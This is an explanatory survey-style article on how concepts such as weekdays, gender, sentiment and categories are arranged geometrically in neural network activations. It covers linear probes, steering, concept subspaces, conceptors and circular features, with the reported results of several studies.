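# The geometry and topology of concept representations in neural network activations

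## What does it mean for a concept to have a shape inside a neural network?

A neural network processes numbers in a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights fixed during training, and passes a new list to the next layer. The list a layer produces for one input is called an activation, and its numbers can be read as the coordinates of a point. In this field, a concept is a property of inputs that can take two or more values, such as the sentiment of a review, the year of an event or the day of the week. When the concept's value changes from input to input, the activations change too, and the arrangement of the resulting points is the concept's shape.

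### Layers, activations and activation space

Most of the networks in question are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes an activation for every token at every layer. The activation that researchers examine most often is the residual stream, a running vector to which each layer adds its output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write it as a sum:

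$$h_\ell(x) = h_0(x) + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the initial vector for the input $x$. The term $\mathrm{Attn}_k$ is the output of layer $k$'s attention module, which moves information between token positions, and $\mathrm{MLP}_k$ is the output of a block that transforms each position separately. According to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), the vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

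Activation space has one axis for each of those entries, and every activation is a point in it. In the residual stream, the choice of axes is arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, along with every weight matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would not change the model's behaviour. (This fails inside an MLP block, because a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately.) Rotation changes the points' coordinates but preserves the distances and angles between them, which is a good reason to study arrangements of activations instead of single entries.

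### From one activation to a cloud

A single activation reveals little about a concept, so researchers run many inputs through a model and record the activation at the same layer and the same kind of token each time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) filled twenty sentence templates with each of the seven days, producing sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train". This gives 140 points. The average of the twenty points for a given day is that day's centroid, and most pictures of the weekday concept show the seven centroids.

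Averaging cancels much of what individual sentences contribute, but it also hides how far the sentences move the points. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) measured this movement for about 1,000 words. They compared each word's position in a neutral prompt with its position in prompts that stressed, for instance, its sensory properties or the feelings it evokes. The most common direction of movement accounted for only 7 to 15 percent of the variation in the displacements. Context therefore does not push every word the same way, and a plot with one dot per word, or per weekday, summarizes clouds of points that differ in width and shape.

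### The vocabulary of linear algebra

A *direction* in activation space specifies which way to go but not how far. The dot product $v \cdot h$ measures how far an activation $h$ lies along a direction $v$ of unit length, and is calculated by multiplying the two entry by entry and adding up the results. A *subspace* is a flat region that passes through the origin and extends forever, such as a plane. A set of directions spans a subspace if mixtures of them reach every point in it. *Rank* counts how many of the directions are independent. For example, three pencils lying on a table and pointing different ways have rank two, because a mixture of two of them reproduces the third.

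A *manifold* is a set of points that looks flat close up, though it may curve overall, and has the same dimension everywhere. A loop of wire has dimension one, since a single number locates a point on it, and the surface of a ball has dimension two. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a small network that learned to predict the next frame in a simulation of a car in a valley. The network's activations for images of the car lie along a curve, on which neighbouring points correspond to neighbouring positions of the car.

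Strictly speaking, no set of recorded activations is a manifold. Chung and Abbott (2021) note in *Neural population geometry* that, in brain recordings, noise and sparse sampling leave only a cloud of points near a supposed surface. The manifold is a hypothesis about where further points would fall. This hypothesis can be wrong, because some sets have no single dimension. A kite on its string, for example, is two-dimensional in the sail and one-dimensional along the string. It is a stratified space, the sail and the string are its *strata*, and the knot where they meet is a singular point.

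To describe how a cloud of $N$ points spreads, one subtracts the mean $\mu$ from every point and computes the *covariance* matrix,

$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(h_i-\mu)(h_i-\mu)^{\top}$$

whose entries record which coordinates rise and fall together. For certain directions $v$, multiplying by $C$ only rescales the direction: $Cv = \lambda v$. The number $\lambda$ is an *eigenvalue*, and it equals the variance of the cloud along $v$. For a cloud shaped like a cigar, the largest eigenvalue belongs to the long axis. These directions, sorted from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, are the *principal components*, and principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the first few.

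The first component reflects whatever varied most in the chosen inputs, which may not be the concept of interest. When Gupta and colleagues used prompts that stated both a clock time and a weekday, the first component explained 19.5 percent of the variance, and almost all of that variance tracked the hour. The weekdays appeared in the second and third components, which explained 13.5 and 11.5 percent.

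The dimension of a manifold also differs from the number of principal components needed to describe the space it lies in. A ring, for example, is one-dimensional but lies in a plane, which has two dimensions. Chung and Abbott explain that responses that depend on two variables lie on a two-dimensional surface, which may bend through many more dimensions. PCA finds the larger flat space that contains the surface, but recovering the surface itself requires nonlinear methods.

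### Geometry and topology

Geometry covers distances, angles and curvature. Topology covers the number of connected pieces, the loops and the enclosed holes, which stay the same however much an object is stretched or bent, as long as it isn't torn or glued together. Pulling a rubber band into a long oval changes its geometry but not its topology, because it is still one piece with one loop. Cutting the band changes its topology by removing the loop, even though hardly any point moves.

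Geometry also depends on how distances and angles are measured. Bau's course notes, *Geometry of Distributed Representations* (2024), describe a proposal by Park, Choe and Veitch to correct the ordinary dot product using a covariance matrix taken from the model's output layer. Under the corrected product, concepts that can vary independently should be at right angles, even where the ordinary product gives another angle. If a linear correction of this kind is reversible, it preserves the topology of the underlying set, including any loops, but it can change estimates of that topology from a finite sample because those estimates are computed from distances.

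Lin and Kriegeskorte (2023), in *The Topology and Geometry of Neural Representations*, treat geometry and topology as two ends of a scale. The geometric end is the full table of distances between a system's responses to different stimuli. The topological end records only which responses are neighbours, meaning closer than some threshold. In between, they choose a lower bound $l$ and an upper bound $u$ and transform each distance $d$:

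$$\mathrm{GT}_{l,u}(d) = \begin{cases} 0 & d \le l \\ (d-l)/(u-l) & l < d < u \\ 1 & d \ge u \end{cases}$$

The reasoning is that differences among very small distances are mostly noise, while differences among very large ones may be specific to one brain or one training run. The test was to identify which network layer, or which area of the human visual system, had produced a set of responses, using other training runs or other people as the reference. Topology-sensitive summaries were robust to noise and individual variation and still distinguished layers and areas.

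### Seven weekdays, four readings

Seven weekday centroids show how much a claim about shape goes beyond the data. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found them in a circle in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. Setting that result aside, at least four readings are possible.

| Reading | Distances between centroids | Directions with variance | Between Monday and Tuesday |
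|---|---|---|---|
| Seven unrelated points | All 21 pairs about equal | Six | Nothing meaningful; Friday is as near to Monday as Tuesday is |
| A line | Grow from Monday to Sunday | One | Intermediate values, such as late on Monday |
| A ring | Grow up to three days apart, then shrink | Two | Intermediate values, as also between Sunday and Monday |
| Seven separate clusters in a circle | Same as for the ring | Two | A gap that no ordinary input fills, with an abrupt switch from one day to the other |

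Both the distances and the eigenvalues distinguish the unrelated points, the line and the ring. Seven equidistant points have six equal nonzero eigenvalues, whereas seven evenly spaced points on a circle of radius $r$ have two, each equal to $r^2/2$. Neither measurement distinguishes the ring from the seven clusters, because the centroids are in the same places in both cases and a smooth closed curve can always be drawn through seven points. Researchers could tell them apart by checking whether any natural input produces an activation between the centroids, and by moving an activation there to see what the model does.

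The line and the ring also imply different paths between days. Getting from Sunday back to Monday means passing through the whole week on a line, but takes a single step on a ring. A straight path from Monday to Thursday stays on the line but leaves the ring. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) moved activations along a fitted curve at a late layer and saw the model's answers pass through the days smoothly and in order. Gupta and colleagues did the same at an early layer, saw the answers change in steps, and concluded that the weekdays behave more like seven discrete states.

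### What is readable, what shape it has, and what the model uses

We need separate evidence to show that the weekday can be read from the activations, that the weekday forms a ring, and that the model calculates with the ring. It is easy to assume that the first claim implies the second, and that the second implies the third.

Researchers usually test whether a concept is readable from activations by training a linear probe, a linear classifier or regression, to predict the concept from them. A probe that succeeds on new inputs shows that the information is present. The probe may still rely on something that merely accompanies the concept, so researchers compare it with a control task in which the labels are random. Even when the information is present, it may not affect the model's output. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes recovered a property well above chance even though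 it was random noise unrelated to the model's task.

To find out whether a model uses the information, one has to intervene. A common test removes a probe's direction $w$ from the activation,

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^{\top}w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

and measures how much the model's performance drops. A large drop is evidence of use, provided the removal did not damage other information along the way. No drop settles little, Barez and colleagues caution, since the model may hold the same information elsewhere. Another test, activation patching, copies an activation, or part of one, from one run into another and checks whether the output follows.

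A probe can read a concept from activations that the network does not use, and it can fail to read the concept from activations that the network does use. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found both cases in vision transformers that count objects. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the tokens covering the objects, but patching those tokens no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, patching them flipped the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found that the features aligned with a truthfulness probe only partly matched those that affected a language model's answers. They split the model's activations into many component features and ranked these first by how closely they aligned with the probe, then by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer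 was to them. Only about 12 percent of the top features appeared in both rankings. Deleting 16 shared features flipped 13 percent of the answers, compared with 6 percent for 16 features that ranked high only on alignment with the probe and 1 percent for random ones.

A model can represent a concept with a clear shape but calculate with it by other means. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta, questions such as which month comes six months after August. The months form a readable circle at the token that names the month, but the model appears to add ordinary numbers instead of rotating around that circle: August is 8, 6 + 8 = 14, and 14 becomes February in later layers. When the researchers patched the relevant part of the activation from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer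 February. Patching from month questions into plain sums produced the expected number, or that number plus 100, in over 60 percent of cases and never produced a month. Circles do take part in the addition, but they have periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers and not the calendar.

### Early history

The idea that a network spreads a concept over many units goes back at least to Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues in 1986. In 1991, Jeffrey Elman used PCA to follow the internal states of a small network as it processed a sentence. The geometry became widely known through word vectors. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Chen and colleagues, 2013) reported that the vector for "King" minus "Man" plus "Woman" is closest to "Queen", as if gender were a fixed step in one direction. *Analogies minus analogy test* (Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar, 2020)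 showed that the standard test behind such results is flawed, but that better measures still reveal regularities in several popular sets of word vectors.

Neuroscientists had begun to describe the joint activity of many neurons as a geometric object. Chung and Abbott describe how activity in the mammalian system that tracks head direction forms a ring. Lin and Kriegeskorte cite grid cells, which help animals navigate and whose joint activity forms the surface of a doughnut. Research on language models long focused on concepts represented as single directions. The superposition hypothesis, for example, holds that a layer stores more of these directions than it has dimensions. Since about 2024, reports of circles, curves and surfaces have led researchers to look for other shapes as well. Barez and colleagues now define a feature as any geometric structure in activation space that predicts a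 concept and is causally relevant to it. They regard the single direction as an approximation that works in some settings.

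## When is a concept a single direction or a flat subspace?

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that neural networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. Elhage and colleagues popularised this wording in 2022. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 447 new papers that used the name in 2025, up from 11 in 2023.

The strong form of the hypothesis covers every concept a network uses, while the weak form covers only some. Circular arrangements, such as that of the weekdays, are counterexamples to the strong form if "direction" means a single dimension. Lee and colleagues point out that the weak form is almost impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that a counterexample was not one of the "some". They propose testing one concept at a time, in a stated model, layer and dataset, with a stated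 tolerance for error.

Whether a concept looks linear also depends on how researchers define it. In a small network trained on moves in the board game Othello, linear probes that distinguished black pieces from white ones were only 62 to 75 percent accurate. Probes that distinguished the current player's pieces from the opponent's reached 99 percent.

### Written, read and changed linearly

The hypothesis can mean at least three things:

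- A concept is written linearly if changing its value always moves the vector in the same direction. The step from "king" to "queen" is then parallel to the step from "man" to "woman".
- A concept can be read linearly if a linear probe recovers its value.
- A concept can be changed linearly if adding a fixed vector changes its value in the output and leaves other concepts alone.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, defined these senses precisely and proved how they are connected at the output of a language model. There, the model has turned the text $x$ into a final activation $\lambda(x)$. It also stores an unembedding vector $\gamma(y)$ for every word $y$ it can produce. The probability of the next word depends on the dot product of the two:

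$$P(y \mid x) \propto \exp\left(\lambda(x)^{\top}\gamma(y)\right)$$

A concept $W$ can be defined by counterfactual pairs, which are pairs of words that differ only in the value of $W$, such as "king" and "queen" for gender. The concept is represented linearly if, for every pair, the difference between the two words' vectors is a positive multiple of the same vector $\bar\gamma_W$.

By the formula for the probabilities, if the next word is either "king" or "queen", the log-odds of "queen" are $\lambda(x)^{\top}(\gamma(\text{queen})-\gamma(\text{king}))$, which is a positive multiple of $\lambda(x)^{\top}\bar\gamma_W$. So $\bar\gamma_W$ works as a linear probe for reading the concept. Unlike a trained probe, it does not pick up accidental correlations. For example, if French texts were mostly about men, a probe trained to detect gender could learn to detect French.

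Changing a concept $W$ requires a second vector, $\bar\lambda_W$, in the space of activations. For gender, this vector is the direction that separates texts such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". Adding it to an activation should raise the odds of "queen" over "king" without affecting any concept that can vary independently of gender. Park and colleagues call such concepts causally separable. Language and gender are an example, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. In symbols, $\bar\lambda_W^{\top}\bar\gamma_W > 0$, and $\bar\lambda_W^{\top}\bar\gamma_Z = 0$ for every concept $Z$ that is causally separable from $W$.

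### Why researchers have to choose an inner product

A concept therefore has one vector for reading and another for changing. To compare them, or to say that two concepts are at right angles, one needs an inner product, a rule that assigns lengths and angles to vectors. The ordinary dot product is one such rule, but training does not single it out. For any invertible matrix $A$, the replacement

$$\gamma(y) \to A\gamma(y), \qquad \lambda(x) \to A^{-\top}\lambda(x)$$

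leaves every dot product $\lambda(x)^{\top}\gamma(y)$ unchanged, and with it every prediction. The angles between concepts do change. The directions $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ are perpendicular, for instance, but doubling the first coordinate turns them into $(2,1)$ and $(2,-1)$, which have a cosine of 0.6. Two models with identical outputs could thus give different answers to the question of whether gender is perpendicular to language.

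A probe's weights and a steering vector are both lists of numbers, but they are different kinds of object because they change differently under the same replacement. When activations are multiplied by an invertible matrix $B$, a steering vector $v$ becomes $Bv$, while probe weights $w$ become $B^{-\top}w$. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, prove that no general rule for converting one into the other respects all such changes without a fixed inner product. Cosines depend on the choice of inner product, but ranks and the dimensions of subspaces do not.

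Park and colleagues choose an inner product that puts causally separable concepts at right angles, and call it a causal inner product. To estimate one, they assume that if a word is drawn at random from the vocabulary, knowing that it is French reveals little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This leads to

$$\langle u, v\rangle_C = u^{\top}\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}v$$

where $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$ is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors. Using this product amounts to whitening the vocabulary, which means rescaling the cloud of word vectors until it has the same variance in every direction. The two vectors of a concept then coincide, since $\bar\lambda_W = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\bar\gamma_W$. The choice is still not unique. In $d$ dimensions, the requirement of right angles leaves $d$ numbers free, and Park and colleagues set them all to one without a principle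 that favours this value.

"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2-7B, each defined by word pairs such as "king" and "queen". For every concept except the relation between a thing and its parts, the difference between a pair's two word vectors pointed in a direction much closer to the average difference for the other pairs than differences between random words did. The vector for French versus Spanish, calculated from word pairs alone, also separated French from Spanish Wikipedia passages. After the prompt "Long live the", adding more and more of the gender vector made "queen" the most likely next word and pushed "king" out of the top five.

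These results support all three senses, but only for a narrow class of concepts. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) notes that the method needs pairs of single tokens, and that one pair can express several concepts. "King" and "queen", for example, differ in gender, first letter and rank in a deck of cards. The proofs apply only to the last layer, whereas probes and steering usually work best in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues list the reason for this mismatch as an open problem.

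### Categories as simplices, hierarchy as right angles

Many concepts have no natural opposite. For example, "not an animal" does not name any particular alternative. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) therefore represents a feature such as "is an animal" by a vector $\ell_w$ that has a definite length as well as a direction. In the whitened space, the dot product of $\ell_w$ with a word's vector should be about the same nonzero number for all animal words and zero for other words.

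A category with several values, such as mammal, bird, fish and reptile, then has one vector per value. These vectors are the corners of a *simplex* if none of them lies in the flat space that passes through the others. Three values give a triangle, and four give a tetrahedron. A simplex with $k$ corners has $k-1$ dimensions, so a category of this kind needs more than a single direction.

The theory also links hierarchy to right angles. If $z$ is a kind of $w$, as a mammal is a kind of animal, then

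$$\ell_w \perp (\ell_z - \ell_w)$$

The step from "animal" to "mammal" adds detail without changing how strongly the vector indicates "animal". The step from "bird" to "mammal" should also be perpendicular to the step from "plant" to "animal". Park and colleagues tested these predictions on the open models Gemma and LLaMA-3, using more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges words in hierarchies.

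### The objection from random concepts

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that almost any set of words would pass these tests. They reran the published code on categories made of unrelated objects and again found simplices and right angles. Joy and sadness came out nearly perpendicular, although one might expect them to point in opposite directions. They also found the same shapes after replacing the model's unembedding vectors with random ones, which contain nothing learned from language.

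High dimension explains much of this. The cosine between two random directions in $n$ dimensions has mean zero and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{n}$. For the Gemma model in question, $n$ is 2,048 and the standard deviation is about 0.02, so we should expect nearly right angles by default. A handful of random vectors in so large a space will also almost always form a simplex, because they almost never lie in a common flat space of lower dimension.

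Whitening makes the effect stronger, since it pushes the word vectors towards being perpendicular to one another. Golechha and colleagues illustrate this with six tokens, a to f, in six dimensions. After whitening, the six vectors are exactly perpendicular. Now call a, b and c "bleggs", and call a alone a "lant". If the vector for a blegg is the average of a, b and c, its dot product with the vector for a lant is 1/3, and its dot product with itself is also 1/3. The step from blegg to lant is therefore perpendicular to blegg, as the theory of hierarchy predicts, even though the categories are meaningless. (Golechha and colleagues use the sum of the three vectors, for which this particular relation fails. It holds for the average.)

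According to Lee and colleagues, Park and colleagues replied by comparing the true parent, "animal", with a random one. They found a right angle between the parent vector and the step from it to "mammal" only for the true parent. Lee and colleagues consider this contrast nearly trivial. A random vector $v$ is nearly perpendicular to $\ell_{\text{mammal}}$, so its dot product with $\ell_{\text{mammal}} - v$ is about $-\lVert v\rVert^2$, which cannot be zero. The contrast does show that the vectors for "mammal" and "animal" overlap, but the mammal words are a subset of the animal words, and the bleggs show that nested lists produce such an overlap whatever they contain.

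The objection makes simplices and right angles much weaker evidence, but it does not affect all of the earlier work. For 26 of the 27 concepts, the word pairs shared a direction in LLaMA-2, while random word pairs did not. The steering results don't depend on right angles between categories. Chance also doesn't explain why related concepts, such as different verb forms, were not perpendicular to each other.

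### Concept subspaces and two tests for them

A concept with many values can be represented by a subspace, which generalizes a single direction. If $y_1, \dots, y_K$ are vectors for the values, the concept subspace is their span. After the overall mean is subtracted, two values need one dimension, while twenty-eight professions may need up to twenty-seven. The span is flat, but the values may form a curve or separate clusters inside it.

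Different methods produce different vectors for the same concept, and hence different subspaces. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, propose two tests of whether a subspace should count as the subspace of a concept.

*Containment* means that the information about the concept is inside the subspace and nowhere else. It is measured by training one probe on the part of the activation inside the subspace and another on what remains after removing that part. The first probe's accuracy, called retention, should be high. The second probe's accuracy, called leakage, should be no better than that of always guessing the most common value.

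*Disentanglement* means that the subspace is free of some other concept. Purity is the error rate of a probe for the other concept inside the subspace, so higher is better. Interference is the error rate for the other concept after the subspace is removed, and it should stay as low as it was before the removal.

They compared five methods. Logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis look for the directions that best separate the values. Centroid PCA and a covariance method use the differences between the average activations for each value. LEACE, a concept-erasure method, also uses the covariance between activations and values, but whitens the activations first. They used separate data to find the subspace, train the probes and test them. The table shows accuracies in percent for two of the methods, on the language model BERT and the speech model HuBERT.

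| Concept | Whole activation | Most common value | Logistic regression: retention / leakage | LEACE: retention / leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (BERT) | 99.1 | 53.5 | 99.3 / 98.7 | 99.3 / 58.6 |
| Profession (BERT) | 74.7 | 30.0 | 77.7 / 63.8 | 76.0 / 30.0 |
| Speech sound (HuBERT) | 87.8 | 7.8 | 87.0 / 85.6 | 82.6 / 29.6 |
| Speaker (HuBERT) | 79.9 | 2.7 | 47.3 / 63.0 | 48.9 / 54.4 |

In BERT, logistic regression and LEACE each find a single direction from which a probe can read gender almost perfectly. Removing the logistic regression direction changes almost nothing, whereas removing the LEACE direction takes away most of what a linear probe can use. This follows from the difference between probe weights and steering vectors. The logistic regression direction is good for reading gender, but removing it leaves a difference between the average activations for men and women, so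 a new probe can still separate them. Removing the LEACE direction brings the averages together. High retention therefore doesn't show that a direction is the only one for a concept, and studies that describe the geometry of a subspace chosen for its retention may be describing one of several.

Disentanglement also depends on the method, and it can be asymmetric. Erasing gender with LEACE raised the error rate for profession slightly, from 25.3 to 26.5 percent, but erasing profession raised the error rate for gender from 0.9 to 15.1 percent. The subspace for the twenty-eight professions has more dimensions than the single one for gender, so it has much more room to overlap with other concepts.

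Speakers were the hardest case. The subspace was fitted on 40 speakers and tested on 40 others, and no method achieved good containment. Fitting on 1,172 speakers while keeping 40 dimensions raised retention for LEACE to 60.9 percent and lowered leakage to 39.7 percent. With 500 of the 768 dimensions, retention was 77.4 percent and leakage 6.9 percent, but the subspace also contained much of the information about speech sounds, and purity dropped from 89.0 to 30.2 percent. For a concept with an open-ended list of values, the size of the subspace depends on how many values the researchers sampled and how much leakage they tolerate. LEACE guarantees zero leakage only on the data used to fit it, and the results for speech sounds in the table show how much leakage can occur on new data.

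### Conceptors: subspaces with soft edges

A *conceptor* gives each direction a weight between zero and one, whereas a subspace either includes a direction or leaves it out. Herbert Jaeger introduced conceptors in 2014. *The Geometry Of Conceptors In Neural-Activation Spaces* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, 2026) studies what they capture in language models.

To build one, researchers collect activations for a concept, subtract a reference point such as their mean, and compute the covariance matrix $R$. They then look for a matrix $C$ that reproduces the centred activations as well as possible while keeping its own entries small. A number $\lambda > 0$ sets the price of large entries. (It has nothing to do with the vectors $\lambda(x)$ above.) The solution is

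$$C = R(R+\lambda I)^{-1}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The conceptor has the same axes as PCA. Along an axis with variance $r$, it multiplies the activation by the gain

$$g = \frac{r}{r+\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, an axis with variance 9 has a gain of 0.9, one with variance 1 has a gain of 0.5, and one with variance 0.1 has a gain of about 0.09. The gain falls gradually as variance decreases, so high-variance directions pass almost unchanged and low-variance ones are mostly suppressed.

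A concept with two poles, such as positive and negative sentiment, supplies two sets of activations. Let their covariances be $R_+$ and $R_-$, their shares of the data $p$ and $q$, and the difference between their means $\delta$. Pooling both sets gives

$$R_{\text{pool}} = R_w + pq\,\delta\delta^{\top}, \qquad R_w = pR_+ + qR_-$$

where $R_w$ is the average spread within the poles and the other term comes from the distance between them. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues prove that the pooled conceptor splits into exactly three parts:

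$$C_{\text{pool}} = \bar C + D_\mu + J_R$$

The first part, $\bar C$, is the average of the conceptors fitted to each pole separately. The second, the mean-separation update $D_\mu$, has rank one and points along $(R_w+\lambda I)^{-1}\delta$, which is the mean difference with less weight on directions where sentences within a pole vary a lot. The third, the covariance-shape update $J_R$, is zero exactly when the two poles have the same covariance, and it can involve many directions.

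An example with one axis and $\lambda = 1$ shows how the parts add up. Suppose the poles have equal shares and variances of 9 and 1. Their separate gains are 0.9 and 0.5, which average 0.7. The average variance is 5, which has a gain of 0.833, so the covariance-shape update is $0.833 - 0.7 = 0.133$. If the means are 4 apart, the distance between the poles adds $\tfrac14 \cdot 16 = 4$ to the variance, raising it to 9 and the gain to 0.9. The mean-separation update is therefore $0.9 - 0.833 = 0.067$.

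### Twenty directions against one

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues tested whether the additional directions matter using reviews from three websites, tweets on five political topics and sentences about fourteen symptoms of depression. They left out one website, topic or symptom, fitted a pooled conceptor to the rest, and computed the mean difference between the two poles in the one left out. Coverage is the share of this difference's squared length that lies in the conceptor's 20 leading directions. The table gives the average coverage in percent at a middle layer of five open models.

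| Model | Sentiment | Political stance | Depression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 75.5 | 51.7 | 69.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 74.3 | 48.5 | 73.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 96.0 | 74.0 | 92.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.6 | 57.7 | 81.6 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 42.7 | 30.3 | 30.3 |

Twenty random directions would cover about 1 percent or less. A fairer comparison is with the mean-difference line, the single direction between the two poles in the fitting data. At the final layer, the 20 directions covered between 14.5 and 56.2 percentage points more than this line. In all 440 tests, they also beat a single direction chosen from twelve candidates by validation on the fitting data, though the chosen candidate was not always the one that worked best on the held-out data. At some early layers of Qwen, however, the mean-difference line did almost as well as the 20 directions for sentiment and depression.

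The gap also depends on what researchers contrast the concept with. In a separate set of sentences, Llama's mean-difference line reproduced 23 percent of the contrast between depressive symptoms and flourishing, while a conceptor with ten directions reproduced 67 percent. When the contrast was with sentences that explicitly deny a symptom, the line reproduced 80 percent and the conceptor 84 percent. Depression thus looks like a single direction when contrasted with denials, but not when contrasted with flourishing. The denials often share words such as "not", so part of their common direction may represent negation.

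More directions do not always help. In OLMo, the line reproduced 19 percent of the contrast between positive and negative sentiment, while the ten leading directions reproduced only 4 percent. The leading directions are those with the most variance, and most of the contrast lay outside them.

### When an extra direction is not part of the concept

A conceptor keeps whatever varies among the sentences used to fit it. Positive reviews vary in how positive they are, but also in topic (a phone battery or a restaurant, for example), length and wording. All of this variation enters $R_+$ and $R_-$ and can produce directions with high gains. These directions can even raise coverage of a new contrast. For example, if unhappy customers write about the manager and happy ones about the food, the mean difference between them includes a difference in topic.

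Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues checked for this by fitting 20 directions to neutral sentences about the same topics. For sentiment in Gemma-2-2B, these directions covered 10 to 12 percent of a held-out contrast, compared with 36 percent for directions from sentences that expressed sentiment. In Qwen, the figures were 19 to 23 percent and 38 percent. The directions from sentences with sentiment covered more in every setting, so the extra directions do contain something related to the concept. But the directions from neutral sentences covered up to about 60 percent as much, and the comparison did not control for wording.

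Using few directions also worked well for detecting and changing the concept. In 25 of 30 settings, a classifier that used only the rank-one mean-separation component predicted the pole of new sentences better than one that used 20 directions, and the two tied in two other settings. The researchers also used conceptors to strengthen the tone of generated text. An AI judge preferred the result to the unedited text in 50 percent of comparisons with a one-direction conceptor, 47 percent with the full conceptor, and 13 percent when the researchers added the mean difference instead. Here, how a direction was applied mattered more than how many were used. One direction can be enough to detect or influence a concept even when many are needed to reproduce how its examples vary.

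### Overlap between concepts

Conceptors also provide a measure of how many directions two concepts share. If the columns of $U_A$ and $U_B$ are the $k$ leading directions of each, their overlap is

$$\mathrm{Overlap}(A,B) = \frac{1}{k}\lVert U_A^{\top}U_B\rVert_F^2$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of all squared entries. It is zero for perpendicular subspaces and one for identical ones. With 20 directions, sentiment and depression had an average overlap of 0.22 to 0.33, depending on the model. Political leaning overlapped with either of them by 0.04 to 0.18. The order was the same at all 168 layers of the five models.

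The overlap is the average share of squared length that one concept's directions lose when the other's are removed. Deleting the sentiment directions would therefore remove between about a fifth and a third of the squared length of the depression directions. It may not remove the same share of their meaning, because the shared directions may again reflect wording. Many of the sentiment and depression sentences are short first-person statements about feelings, such as "I feel great today", while the political ones express views on policy.

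## Which concepts lie on curves, rings or other curved surfaces?

Points in a flat subspace can be arranged in many ways. In a plane, for example, the latitudes and longitudes of cities fill a patch, while the months of the year may form a ring. Most of the rings and curves found so far represent concepts whose values have natural distances between them, such as dates, quantities and places.

### Features that do not split into simpler ones

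In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels and colleagues proposed a test for telling a ring from two unrelated concepts that happen to share a plane. They call a multi-dimensional feature *reducible* if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two parts, $a$ and $b$, in either of these ways:

- The parts are statistically independent, so that $p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$. Latitude and longitude are roughly like this.
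- The feature is a mixture of two groups of inputs that never overlap, and $b$ is zero throughout one of the groups. An example is a set of dog breeds in which every breed has its own direction.

A feature that does not split in either way is *irreducible*. An evenly filled ring is an example. Its horizontal and vertical coordinates are uncorrelated but not independent, because a point at the far right must be at middle height. The ring is also not a mixture, because a straight line meets it in at most two points.

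Real activations are noisy, so the test uses two scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the parts over all rotations. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and is zero if they are independent. The mixture index is the largest share of points that lies in a narrow band around a line. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index. For weekdays, irreducibility can only be a matter of degree. Seven exact points would fail the strict definition, because a line through one of them separates it from the rest.

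Engels and colleagues searched for such features with sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. The dictionary tends to represent a ring with many similar directions spaced around it, because training penalizes active entries and two fixed axes would both have to be active at almost every point. The researchers grouped similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and scored the resulting clouds of points. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, the weekdays ranked 9th, the years of the twentieth century 15th and the months 28th. Mistral 7B, an open model, also had rings for weekdays and months. The rings usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first tracked how strongly the feature was active, which makes the whole shape more like a cone. Few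 other groups were interpretable, and it remained unclear whether such features are rare or the method missed them.

### What the rings do in calendar arithmetic

The researchers next tested whether models use the rings to complete prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125 correctly. The researchers fitted a linear map from the first five principal components at the day's token to a circle. They then replaced the point for one day with the ideal point for another, and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying in the whole activation from a prompt about the other day, so the two coordinates contained most of the information the models used to identify the starting day.

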